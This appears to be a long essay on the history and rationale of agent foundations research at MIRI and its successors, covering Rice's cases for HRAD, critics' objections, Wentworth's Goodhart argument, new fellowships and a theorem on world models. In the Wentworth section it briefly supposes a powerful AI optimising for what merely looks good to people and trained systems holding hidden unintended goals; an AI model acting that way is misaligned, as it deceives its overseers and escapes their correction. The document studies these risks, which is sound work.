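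Rice found the most support for the deconfusion case. Demski's remark about being confused fits it, and so does Soares's statement that the research should help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure. Some of the progress Soares described in his 2018 update was also not mathematical, such as getting people to stop going in circles when they talked about AI risk. Critics can reject this case by denying that imprecise theories help, or by arguing that another approach, such as Christiano's, would clear up the confusion better.

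The building case fits MIRI's favourite historical examples, Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and James Clerk Maxwell, who all produced precise mathematical theories. It also fits Demski's belief that people will one day be able to build agents from the ground up. The resulting theory wouldn't predict exactly what a neural network will do, but people who had it would understand agents well enough to make rough predictions about neural networks too. Rice read Shah and Christiano as doubting that such a theory exists, and Dewey as doubting that it would help.

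Rice mostly didn't think MIRI held the prediction case, but suspected that some of MIRI's critics believed it did. Dewey might have been one of them, though Rice found it hard to tell from his essay.

Rice then combined the three cases into one condition, under which HRAD deserves top priority if research on making machine learning safe isn't promising and at least one of the cases succeeds. A critic who is equally pessimistic about machine learning therefore has to defeat all three. This gives defenders an advantage when nobody has said which case they are defending. If the critic shows that no precise theory of reasoning exists, a defender can reply that the goal was to become less confused.

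Rice's working notes, *Something like realism about rationality*, show how hard it was to get this far. In them, Rice guesses that Demski would reject Shah's third premise, while Soares and Yudkowsky would reject the first. Rice also adds a fourth premise, since even a precise theory may be hard to apply to AI systems that people built without it, and then wonders whether the confusion really comes from what "precise" means. The notes describe Shah as doubting that a precise theory would help, but the post describes him as doubting that MIRI could ever have one, so Rice, a careful reader, had trouble working out Shah's position even though Shah had explained it at length.

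### Corrections from people who knew the work

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that the deconfusion and building cases sounded "approximately right". In his version, researchers use mathematics to understand reasoning better. This also improves their informal descriptions of it, partly by showing them they were using the wrong concepts. He didn't think anyone could have a theory that predicts any agent by the time advanced AI first appears. He hadn't checked his answer with MIRI's researchers, and said they had different views of how the world is most likely to get safe AI. He also thought it was hard to say what becoming less confused will look like while you are still confused.

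Rice had asked people which of the three worlds they were in, and Bensinger's reply suggests that MIRI had no single answer. His last remark is reasonable, but it gives outsiders little to evaluate, because one could make the same remark about almost any research on a confusing subject, including research that will never lead anywhere.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, did aim at the prediction case. He expected the problem to be directly solvable and thought this was enough to make HRAD-style research by far the highest priority, though other arguments might also be enough. He later compared his goal to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains properties such as temperature and pressure through the behaviour of huge numbers of particles. In principle you could calculate everything about a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice you can't predict much of interest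 without statistical mechanics. Wentworth wanted a theory of agents that would be useful in roughly this way.

Vanessa Kosoy thought this was too ambitious. Rice's theorem in computer science, named after a different Rice, shows that no general method can determine, for every program, an interesting fact about its behaviour, such as whether it will ever print a 0. Kosoy concluded that researchers would need at least some restrictions on an agent's design. Wentworth's comparison suggests a possible answer, since statistical mechanics is useful even though it doesn't work for every imaginable arrangement of particles.

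Kosoy preferred to classify the goals of theoretical research by how strong a guarantee of safety they would give:

- **Plan A** is a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof or very strong evidence that the algorithm meets the definition. Cryptographers are in a similar position with their best methods.
- **Plan B** is a practical algorithm without a proof, modelled on an impractical one that has a proof. Q-learning, for example, is a method that provably learns which actions are best. Deep Q-learning is a practical method based on it, but nobody knows of a similar guarantee.
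- **Plan C** is a rigorous account of every way that alignment could fail, with informal arguments and experiments suggesting that a particular algorithm avoids them all.

She thought a sane civilisation would wait for Plan A before building advanced AI, but that in the real world people should use the best plan that is ready when competing projects become too dangerous to ignore.

Another commenter pointed out that in all three cases Rice starts from HRAD and asks what it could deliver. An alternative is to start from the work that mainstream researchers will finish before they build advanced AI, and ask what is the least extra work that would make it safe. Researchers would then choose questions that probably belong to this extra work, that someone can start on today, and that would help with the rest of it without bringing advanced AI closer. On this view, HRAD could be an overwhelming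 priority even if nobody ever builds an agent from it. This is close to how Soares and Fallenstein chose the problems for their 2014 agenda.

### The paper of 2022

Rice and Manheim turned the post into a paper, with feedback from Bensinger, Shah and Wentworth among others. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, give four arguments:

1. **Incidental utility:** the research improves people's understanding of some topics that matter for safety, whether or not it is the best use of their time.
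2. **Deconfusion:** people have no hope of aligning advanced AI until they are less confused about agency.
3. **Precise specification:** people can find a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, and need it to align AI.
4. **Prediction:** people can find a theory exact enough to analyse any AI system, and need it to align AI.

Incidental utility is the mild claim that Rice left out in 2020. Rice and Manheim credit it to Wei Dai, who argued that decision theory could help people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures. They also cite Dai for the worry that such research might do more harm than good by speeding up AI, which Dai had given as a reason for no longer working on decision theory.

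The other three arguments are Rice's original cases under new names, but precise specification and prediction are now special cases of deconfusion rather than alternatives to it, since anyone who had either kind of theory would also be much less confused. Rice and Manheim also say more clearly who holds each argument. They name only Wentworth as making the prediction argument, and found no MIRI researcher who made it. For precise specification, they cite Demski, who thought it was possible but didn't necessarily say he was working towards it, and an old remark of Yudkowsky's about AI research in general. Deconfusion is the only one of the three that they can clearly trace to several people at MIRI.

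The paper may be less accurate than the post in one respect. Rice had written in 2020 that people were "likely to screw up alignment" without this research, but Rice and Manheim present the last three arguments as claims that alignment is impossible without it. Soares had said only that it would be very hard, which could still be true if the stronger claim were refuted.

Rice and Manheim's appendix quotes four people from MIRI in support of the deconfusion argument. The quotations come from an email by Yudkowsky, a post by Bensinger, and forum comments by Demski and Soares, rather than from technical papers. After two more years and help from people on both sides, Rice and Manheim still wrote that "the specific way in which HRAD helps with alignment has been vague". They didn't try to decide whether any of the arguments was correct.

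### Misunderstandings and real disagreements

Better explanations can resolve a disagreement only if it comes from not knowing what the other side thinks. Some of Ngo's disagreements were of this kind. He wrote under Rice's post that he had realised more than once that "the criticism wasn't aimed at a crux for people actually working on it", a crux being a point that would change someone's mind about the larger question. He blamed this partly on the lack of a clearly stated position, which meant that critics had to work out the case before they could rebut it. He still didn't know how far MIRI's researchers would disagree with his current view.

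In Ngo's exchange with Demski, a misunderstanding turned into a real disagreement. Ngo had thought MIRI was trying to find out how intelligence works in practice, as a biologist might study how hearts and nerves keep an animal alive. From Demski's reply, he gathered that MIRI first wanted to know what intelligence is, as physicists eventually learned that an electric current is a flow of electrons. He said this made Demski's earlier objection much easier to understand.

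But Ngo still thought MIRI was taking the wrong approach by studying perfect reasoners. He doubted that "perfect fitness" means anything, since we can't say what an animal with unlimited offspring would be like, and he thought perfect rationality might be equally meaningless. Demski partly agreed that the field might put too much emphasis on perfection. He replied that researchers had inherited the ideal from older theories and were trying to make it more realistic, as in logical induction, which deals with reasoners whose computing power is limited. Ngo answered that if the ideal makes no sense, starting from it won't lead to much progress. By this point each understood the other well enough to say where they disagreed. Ngo later came to hold a view very close to the realism he had criticised.

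Shah's objection about levels is mostly a real disagreement. He summarised all three of Rice's cases for his newsletter, including the two that Bensinger had called approximately right, without changing his opinion. He welcomed some deconfusion, and thought it important that people no longer say we could just unplug a dangerous AI, because that idea is directly about AI safety. He objected to research on more distant topics, and describing those topics better wouldn't bring them closer to the AI systems people build.

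Kosoy's clearer statement of her three plans did make a difference. Shah said he was more optimistic about her work than about HRAD because he could easily see how it advanced those plans. Kosoy replied that HRAD was connected to them too. For example, an AI would need a good account of counterfactuals to translate what its user knows into its own point of view. She agreed that a high-level plan was important for keeping research on course. Some of Shah's doubts about HRAD may therefore have come from the absence of such a plan.

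Christiano's doubts probably don't come from a misunderstanding, since he had spent weeks at MIRI's workshops. Taylor's summary of his views includes the intuition that good reasoning is probably messy in its details. Wentworth's disagreement with Bensinger and Kosoy about prediction also seems real, and all three were sympathetic to theoretical research.

Dewey's position is harder to classify. He published *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* as an imperfect snapshot of his beliefs, so that people could correct him. Soares replied that he couldn't tell whether they had miscommunicated about what he meant by "basic insights" or disagreed about how useful principled justifications are to engineers. In another set of notes, *Goalpost for usefulness of HRAD work*, Rice suggests that the two sides used different standards. Supporters gave examples like Turing and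 Shannon and counted better understanding as success, while critics looked for complete sets of axioms that people had used in real AI systems. Dewey's failure to find such axioms matters a lot by the critics' standard but hardly at all by the supporters'. Rice also noted that the historical examples may mislead, because people remember the attempts at formal theory that succeeded.

Later critics have had the same trouble finding a position to attack. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a draft essay, complains that people fail at this research and give up without showing that it couldn't have worked. A footnote acknowledges "great introductions" to the field and to MIRI's research, but reports finding none to MIRI's general direction. The essay therefore begins by trying to establish what kind of theory the field is looking for, and asks whether a solution would still work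 in a universe with the same mathematics but different physics.

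## Later explanations and the newcomers who read them

In June 2024 MIRI announced in its newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. By then MIRI was concentrating on persuading policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become steadily more pessimistic about this kind of research producing significant results in time, because AI was improving so quickly. MIRI considered changing the team's focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, and decided against both.

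Soares and Yudkowsky were worried about the time left, which is different from rejecting the reasons for the research. Garrabrant had said in 2018 that his team's work was more likely to help if advanced AI was a long way off. But two of the people who had explained the research most often now had other priorities, so newcomers had to learn the reasons from somebody else.

Abram Demski carried on with roughly the same work after several people inside and outside MIRI advised him to. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he calls his main programme "tiling agents". He wants to know when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep certain properties, such as those that make it safe. This is the problem of trusting a successor from the 2014 agenda. Demski also wants the research to show when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and a newcomer needs much less explanation to see why that matters.

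He also said that MIRI's secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out. People there had always had the idea that "if we came up with something sufficiently good, something would happen", but he never knew what would happen. He thought secret research went more slowly because nobody outside could respond to it, though he noted that some people at MIRI believed the opposite. This is only his impression, and Soares likewise had little more than impressions to support his argument that privacy would speed up research.

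Demski's later work has been much more open. In the *Understanding Trust project update* of January 2026, he reports that he had funding for 2025 and 2026 and had published two papers through Iliad, the organiser of the field's conferences. The first, *Understanding Trust*, treats an agent's rewriting of itself as a special kind of action whose effects are certain. The second, *Communication & Trust*, assumes that any action might disrupt the agent's thinking, which better fits an agent made of ordinary parts. He also wrote a post every day in November 2025 and began uploading recordings of his research meetings, though he disliked listening to himself and found the recordings hard to edit.

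### Wentworth's argument from Goodhart's law

John Wentworth tried to give newcomers a direct explanation in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), two years before the team left MIRI. He imagines someone who wonders why otherwise sensible people work on questions like how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. This person looks for an explanation and finds pieces of a worldview scattered across many posts, plus one post, presumably the rocket dialogue, that answers entirely in metaphor.

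Wentworth starts from the most obvious plan for making AI safe. People label plans or outcomes as good or bad, and developers train a system to pursue the good ones. The familiar method of training chatbots on human feedback is one version of this. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. People will label some bad things as good, so the system will learn to produce things that look good to them.
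2. Even if every label is right, the system may learn a goal that fits the labels only in training. Wentworth, too, compares this to evolution, and his example is that people use condoms.
3. Both flaws are tolerable in ordinary circumstances. They become disastrous when a powerful system optimises hard for the wrong thing.
4. To prevent this, people need definitions of the relevant concepts that still work however hard a system optimises. Wentworth calls these "True Names".
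5. The first flaw calls for a True Name for human values, for something that points to them, or for a substitute such as an AI's willingness to accept correction. The second calls for True Names for goals and optimisers, so that people can inspect a trained system for goals they didn't intend.
6. Anyone who looks for these soon needs True Names for their components, such as world models, abstraction, counterfactuals and embeddedness.

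The third step is Goodhart's law, which Demski and Garrabrant had also used. Wentworth illustrates it with a story about a Soviet nail factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded quantity, and lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight. A powerful AI system that aims for whatever looks good to people might similarly build a world that looks wonderful but has nothing behind the façade, perhaps not even living people.

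Wentworth argues that some measures don't fail in this way, though many people conclude that all of them must. He gives the example of a secure device that leaks a faint radio signal. Zero correlation between the leak and the signals inside isn't enough to make the device secure. Suppose the signal inside is −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the signal. The designers should require zero mutual information, a quantity that measures everything you can learn about one signal from another. If it is zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the signals inside from the leak, however clever they are.

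A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that mutual information in the real world is never exactly zero. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a measure is wrong by at most 1 point everywhere, choosing the option that scores highest loses you at most 2 points, because your choice may score 1 too high and the best option 1 too low. The danger comes from measures that are accurate in familiar cases and badly wrong in strange ones, because optimisation tends to find the strange ones. This makes finding a True Name a little less daunting, since it may contain small errors as long as they stay small everywhere.

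Wentworth also considers whether people might succeed by luck, since markets and reputations gave us good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. He replies that people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often disastrously, and that an AI system with either of the two flaws he describes would look fine at first. He thinks there is plenty of other evidence against succeeding by luck, but he leaves it for another post. This is a large omission, because a reader who expects ordinary engineering to work well enough doesn't need True Names.

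The sixth step is the weakest. Wentworth says researchers "quickly find themselves" looking for the components and then lists them, but he doesn't show why someone who wants to inspect a neural network for a hidden goal needs a theory of counterfactuals. The fifth step is also uncertain, since he adds "insofar as such a thing exists" when he mentions a True Name for human values. One commenter doubted that such a True Name would be nearly as clean as mutual information, because people's values are messy and so is whatever we might use to point to them.

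Wentworth's motivation is compatible with MIRI's, but his argument is different. MIRI's researchers said they were confused about agency and usually didn't try to link a problem to a particular failure. Wentworth begins with two failures and works back to the problems, which is what Daniel Dewey had asked for in 2017. Wentworth also sets a higher standard of success. Soares hoped that people would think more clearly, with or without an exact theory, whereas Wentworth wants definitions that people can prove things about and also test in practice. His argument also supports a different list of topics, which includes world models, counterfactuals and his own subject, abstraction, but not logical uncertainty.

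Wentworth thought his essay "mostly fails" because it gives abstract reasons without conveying the intuitions behind them. To convey those intuitions, he would have had to follow the various paths that led researchers to these questions. But at least one reader commented that the essay had motivated them to do agent foundations research.

### Altair's essay and its readers

Alex Altair leads Dovetail, a small research group in agent foundations. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) tries to explain what kind of activity the research is, and opens by admitting that the field's ideas "are not well-communicated". He asks readers to help him understand them better in the comments, so the page also shows how several people interpreted his explanation.

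People often ask Altair what experiments he plans to run, and some suspect the field is detached from reality when he has none. He compares this to asking why he hasn't soldered up a prototype. In *Agent foundations* he explains that he can't experiment on very powerful agents, because they don't exist and would be dangerous if they did, and that he thinks present AI models don't show the phenomenon he is trying to understand. He also thinks researchers already have enough information about agents from ordinary life but don't understand it, much as a mathematician can know all the axioms without knowing whether a conjecture is true.

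His main comparison is with the theory of computation, which he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out without inventing the transistor if they had believed the world depended on it. He expects there are similarly natural concepts of a powerful optimiser that doesn't run out of control and of an agent that accepts correction, and that finding them would make the future safer. He is "pretty sure" of this but gives little argument for it, so the essay explains the method better than the motivation.

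Mateusz Bagiński reported that a passage by Altair made the idea clear to him. He had assumed that if someone proved a surprising theorem about a class of agents that includes humans, other people should check it by experiment. Altair writes that people designed general-purpose programming languages before they built computers that could run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before quantum computers existed. He adds that Alan Turing developed the theory of computation in order to build better computers, probably without any experiments. After reading this, Bagiński realized that armchair reasoning, whiteboard work and computer-checked proofs might be enough.

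He still didn't know whether they would be. Agency might turn out to be like the complex systems that scientists study by simulation and observation, where surprising facts often come before the theory. Bagiński was also far from a typical newcomer. According to Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, a page for potential donors, he studied cognitive science, worked as a programmer, helped build an AI safety information site, and chose agent foundations because he thought it was important, neglected and suited to him. He came to understand how the field could make progress without experiments, but he probably didn't need Altair to tell him why it mattered.

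Part of the passage may also be wrong. One commenter, gjm, thought that Turing's practical work on computers grew out of his theory, not the other way round. Another, dsj, recalled from a biography that Turing devised the theory to settle a question in pure mathematics. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version. If these readers are right, Turing is still an example of someone who made progress by thinking, but a poor example of someone who set out to understand a thing in order to build it safely, as agent foundations researchers are trying to do.

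The highest-scoring comment came from an anonymous critic who doesn't work on AI safety. They thanked Altair for trying, but said the essay left them as unsatisfied as virtually every other attempt to explain the field on LessWrong. They didn't blame the writers. In a footnote, they said the explanations were unsatisfying "because agent foundations doesn't make sense".

The critic's main question was why anyone would trust Altair's theory about the first really powerful systems if it couldn't explain humans or existing AI models. Altair can't study a superintelligence, but he can study humans and easily test AI models that are somewhat intelligent and somewhat agent-like. The first powerful systems may well be messy too, as Soares himself had predicted. The critic also thought the comparison with computation assumed what Altair needed to show. Some intuitive ideas have a neat mathematical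 form, but most don't, and we remember the ones that do. The critic wanted agent foundations research to establish how far humans and AI systems really behave like agents, and didn't think anyone could do that by theory alone.

Another commenter, aysja, replied that many of our most important scientific concepts came from thinking. Their examples include Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be made of a crystal with no repeating pattern. Aysja added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a low success rate can be acceptable if the successes are valuable enough. The critic answered that these ideas earned acceptance only after people had tested them. I think both are right about the history, and that they disagree mainly about how long researchers can reasonably work before testing anything.

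Altair himself replied that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality, and that he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched it. He planned to look for practical uses as soon as he had a theory that made strong claims, but he had none to test yet. After a little over three years of work, he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. He also said that his goal was entirely to reduce the risk from AI. The critic believed him, but said that neither this essay nor the others on LessWrong had made the connection between the research and that goal clear.

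A third reader, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test because its distinctive effects appear only at extreme energies. Altair called this a misconception, at least about his own work, because he wanted a theory that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is hard to reconcile with his essay, where he says that present models don't show the phenomenon at all. He may mean that a finished theory would cover weak agents as well as powerful ones, but a newcomer would have to read the comments to learn this.

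As an example of such a prediction, Cole Wyeth said he had expected language models to imitate Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor reasonably well without special training, and apparently they do. He called the connection very loose.

A short explanation can leave a lot open even for interested readers, as the comments on Altair's essay show. One commenter asked whether the field was only about detecting and controlling agency in AI systems or also included teaching AI systems to recognise agency in others. Altair told Showell that agent foundations is "not a cohesive field yet" and that the existing work isn't easy to understand.

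### How people enter now

Altair advertised the first Dovetail fellowship in September 2024. In his *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he writes that he received 14 applications and accepted three people, who joined someone from an earlier project of his. A $60,000 grant paid for the programme, and the fellows earned $25 an hour. They spent most of the first three months getting up to speed, as had happened in the earlier project, so he extended the fellowship by four months.

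| Route | People | Subject | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail, first three months | Four fellows | Four separate projects | Four explanatory posts, two with small results, two opinion pieces, no papers |
| Demski's AI Safety Camp project, spring 2025 | Four mentees | Trust between agents | Two mentees became co-authors of *Understanding Trust* |
| Dovetail, winter 2025–26 | Five fellows announced talks | World models, rewards, the structure of policies, computational mechanics | Talks, and a paper by Santiago Cifuentes |
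| AFFINE seminar, spring 2026 | Thirty participants | The hardest parts of alignment | None required |

Altair noticed that his applicants either already belonged in spirit to the agent foundations or LessWrong community or seemed to be applying for anything related to AI. He turned down people who clearly weren't interested in agent foundations for its own sake. This is sensible for a small programme, but it selects people who already find the questions compelling, as MIRI's workshops did.

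He asked fellows to write explanations of other people's research, partly because writing one shows you where your understanding stops. He also started a wiki, because he had found it very hard to write one standard explanation of his research. Applicants and funders need more detail on different parts, and a wiki lets each reader look up what they are missing. He thought the wiki should be about twice as long and better explained. According to its page on *Deconfusion*, researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, but are still too confused to define them. This is candid, but it gives newcomers who don't share the intuitions little reason to adopt them.

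AFFINE, the network through which several of MIRI's former researchers had applied for money, instead invited people to stay at Hostačov, near Prague, from 28 April to 28 May 2026, with free food and lodging. Demski and Vanessa Kosoy were among the mentors. In *AFFINE: A Retrospective* (2026), the organisers explain that there aren't enough good mentors, so they built an app in which participants could list topics they were willing to explain to each other. They wanted people to keep the whole alignment problem in mind without worrying about producing anything. Participants didn't believe at first that nobody would judge their output, and halfway through the month the organisers paused the programme to tell them to focus less on it.

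Participants gave the seminar an average of 8.6 out of 10 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. They may have rated it generously because they had just spent a month with new friends in a Bohemian chateau, and the organisers cautioned against taking the numbers too seriously. The organisers didn't report whether participants could state the case for foundational research afterwards, or whether they accepted it. A second seminar is scheduled for January, according to Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*.

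Researchers who are already active can also meet at Iliad's conferences, the third of which was held at Carnegie Mellon in March 2026. Iliad has also published Demski's papers, giving this work the kind of outlet that Soares said it lacked in 2018.

### A theorem about world models

One Dovetail fellow's project started from a theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), they proved that any agent good enough at a wide range of long tasks must have learned how its world works. More exactly, someone who knows only what the agent would do when given various goals can estimate the probability of each result of each action, and the estimates get more accurate as the agent masters longer tasks.

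The theorem assumes a simple world with a finite number of states, where the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a room and then pressing a switch, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so with δ = 0.5 it succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent.

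To see how the proof works, imagine a robot and a switch that opens a door 70% of the time. You don't know this figure, and you can learn it only by giving the robot goals. You tell the robot to press a blue or a red button and then use the switch 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed blue and the door opens at most 40 times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than 40 times. The second is much more likely, so a competent robot presses red. If you change 40 to 90, it presses blue. By trying the numbers in between, you find that its choice changes at around 70, and so you learn how reliable the switch is, even if "70%" isn't written anywhere in the robot's memory.

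If the true probability is p, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with 100 uses of the switch has depth 201, counting two steps for each use and one for the button. The estimate of 70% is then off by at most 4.6 percentage points for a perfect robot, and at most 6.5 for a robot that does only half as well. The error can be made as small as you like by using longer tasks.

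The result depends on the agent planning ahead. Richens and colleagues also proved that you can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from an agent that is perfect at choosing its immediate next state but has no skill at longer goals. Even a good agent may know little about rare events, because an error of one percentage point hardly matters for a switch that works 70% of the time but is a hundred times the probability of something that happens once in ten thousand tries. This limits the theorem's use for safety, since many of the events people worry about are rare.

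Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can only partly see. For random agents, δ has to be below one half. This is because exactly one of the two outcomes in the example will happen, so a robot that tosses a coin to choose a button will succeed half the time without knowing anything about the switch. Cifuentes also showed that the agent only needs to be good at goals that offer two alternatives, a far smaller set than all goals of the same depth. ARIA, a British government research agency, funded the work.

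This is a clear result, and it comes from a fellow who joined only in November 2025. Its topic, world models, was already on the 2014 agenda. But the agent in the theorem is much more like Alexei, who is outside his video game, than Emmy, who is inside her world. Hiding part of the world from the agent makes the situation more realistic, but the agent is still outside that world.

The theorem partly answers the question Altair's critic asked about present AI. It applies to any agent that meets the conditions, however it was trained. In tests, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate world models even from agents that fell well short of the required competence. A theory of agents can therefore yield claims that researchers can test on existing systems, at least in small artificial worlds. The fellows' other subjects were similarly broad. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists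 a talk on the idea that rewards can express any goal, and an introduction to computational mechanics, which studies how much a system must remember to predict a process.

### Old reasons and new ones

The argument for deconfusion has barely changed. Demski still thinks that confusion about concepts such as human values is what holds AI safety back, and AFFINE's organisers say that nobody has yet stated the central problems satisfactorily. The historical comparisons are also still in use, and Altair has added cosmologists and nuclear physicists to them. Bagiński's reasons for choosing the field resemble two of the tests that Soares and Fallenstein set in 2014, that a problem should be important for alignment and that few people should already be working on it.

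The explanation of how theory will help has changed more. In 2016, Soares hoped that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI people built first. Developers have since made that choice, and Demski hopes for advice that engineers can use on systems such as language models. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for prospective mentees, summarises his argument. A safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe, and nobody yet knows how to construct such an argument for an intelligent system. Observations of intelligent agents are harder to generalise than others, because an agent can break a reliable pattern, often on purpose. He therefore starts with the simplest case, an agent that has to decide whether to trust itself.

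This is probably the easiest of the newer arguments for an outsider to follow. It is also a better answer than Altair's to people who ask for experiments, since it explains why results from today's systems might not hold for more capable ones. But it doesn't show that studying self-trust will lead to a usable safety argument. Whether it does still depends on a researcher's judgement about which simple case to study first, as it did with late digits of pi.

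Researchers now also try to describe existing agents, and put less emphasis on designing one from scratch. Examples include the world-models theorem and Wentworth's hope of inspecting a trained system for its goals. Altair's critic had quoted an old criticism of the field by Richard Ngo. Ngo wrote under the essay that he had changed his mind and now wanted to treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

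Logical uncertainty has lost its central place. Soares once described the whole AI problem in those terms, but Demski tells applicants that it matters less to be familiar with logical induction than with updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything. None of the announced Dovetail talks was about logical uncertainty, but Iliad still included logical induction in the programme for its 2026 conference.

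AFFINE's organisers give a newer reason for teaching people to choose problems well. AI models have become very good at clearly specified mathematics and programming tasks, and the organisers expect them to improve more slowly at finding the right question. They quote Demski, who felt that with Anthropic's Claude 4.8 he could "just keep going and keep making progress". Only a year or so earlier, Altair had wanted to pay people to write computer-checked proofs of two known theorems but gave up because of the cost. The organisers think that AI companies will hand much of alignment research to AI systems by default, and that people will struggle to judge work they couldn't do themselves. They conclude that finding the right questions will be the decisive skill. They have an interest in this conclusion because they run a seminar that teaches the skill. If they are right, passing on the reasons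 for choosing a problem has become more important than passing on the techniques for solving it.

Demski's advice to applicants fits this view. He writes that an applicant's fit for his project is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. A strong mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to tell which assumptions and theorems are interesting. The ability to tell is close to what MIRI called research taste. Demski offers to discuss possible topics with each person until they settle on one.

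Most of the newcomers had this kind of help. The Dovetail fellows had Altair, a weekly meeting and an online chat group, and they arranged to read papers and textbooks together. AFFINE's participants had mentors and each other. Someone who began working full time with Wentworth in 2026 found that a few hours of explanation from him provided about a week of material to think about, much of which Wentworth had never properly written down. Cifuentes had read LessWrong without posting since 2023, so reading may have been enough to create the interest, but Cifuentes began doing research with a fellowship.
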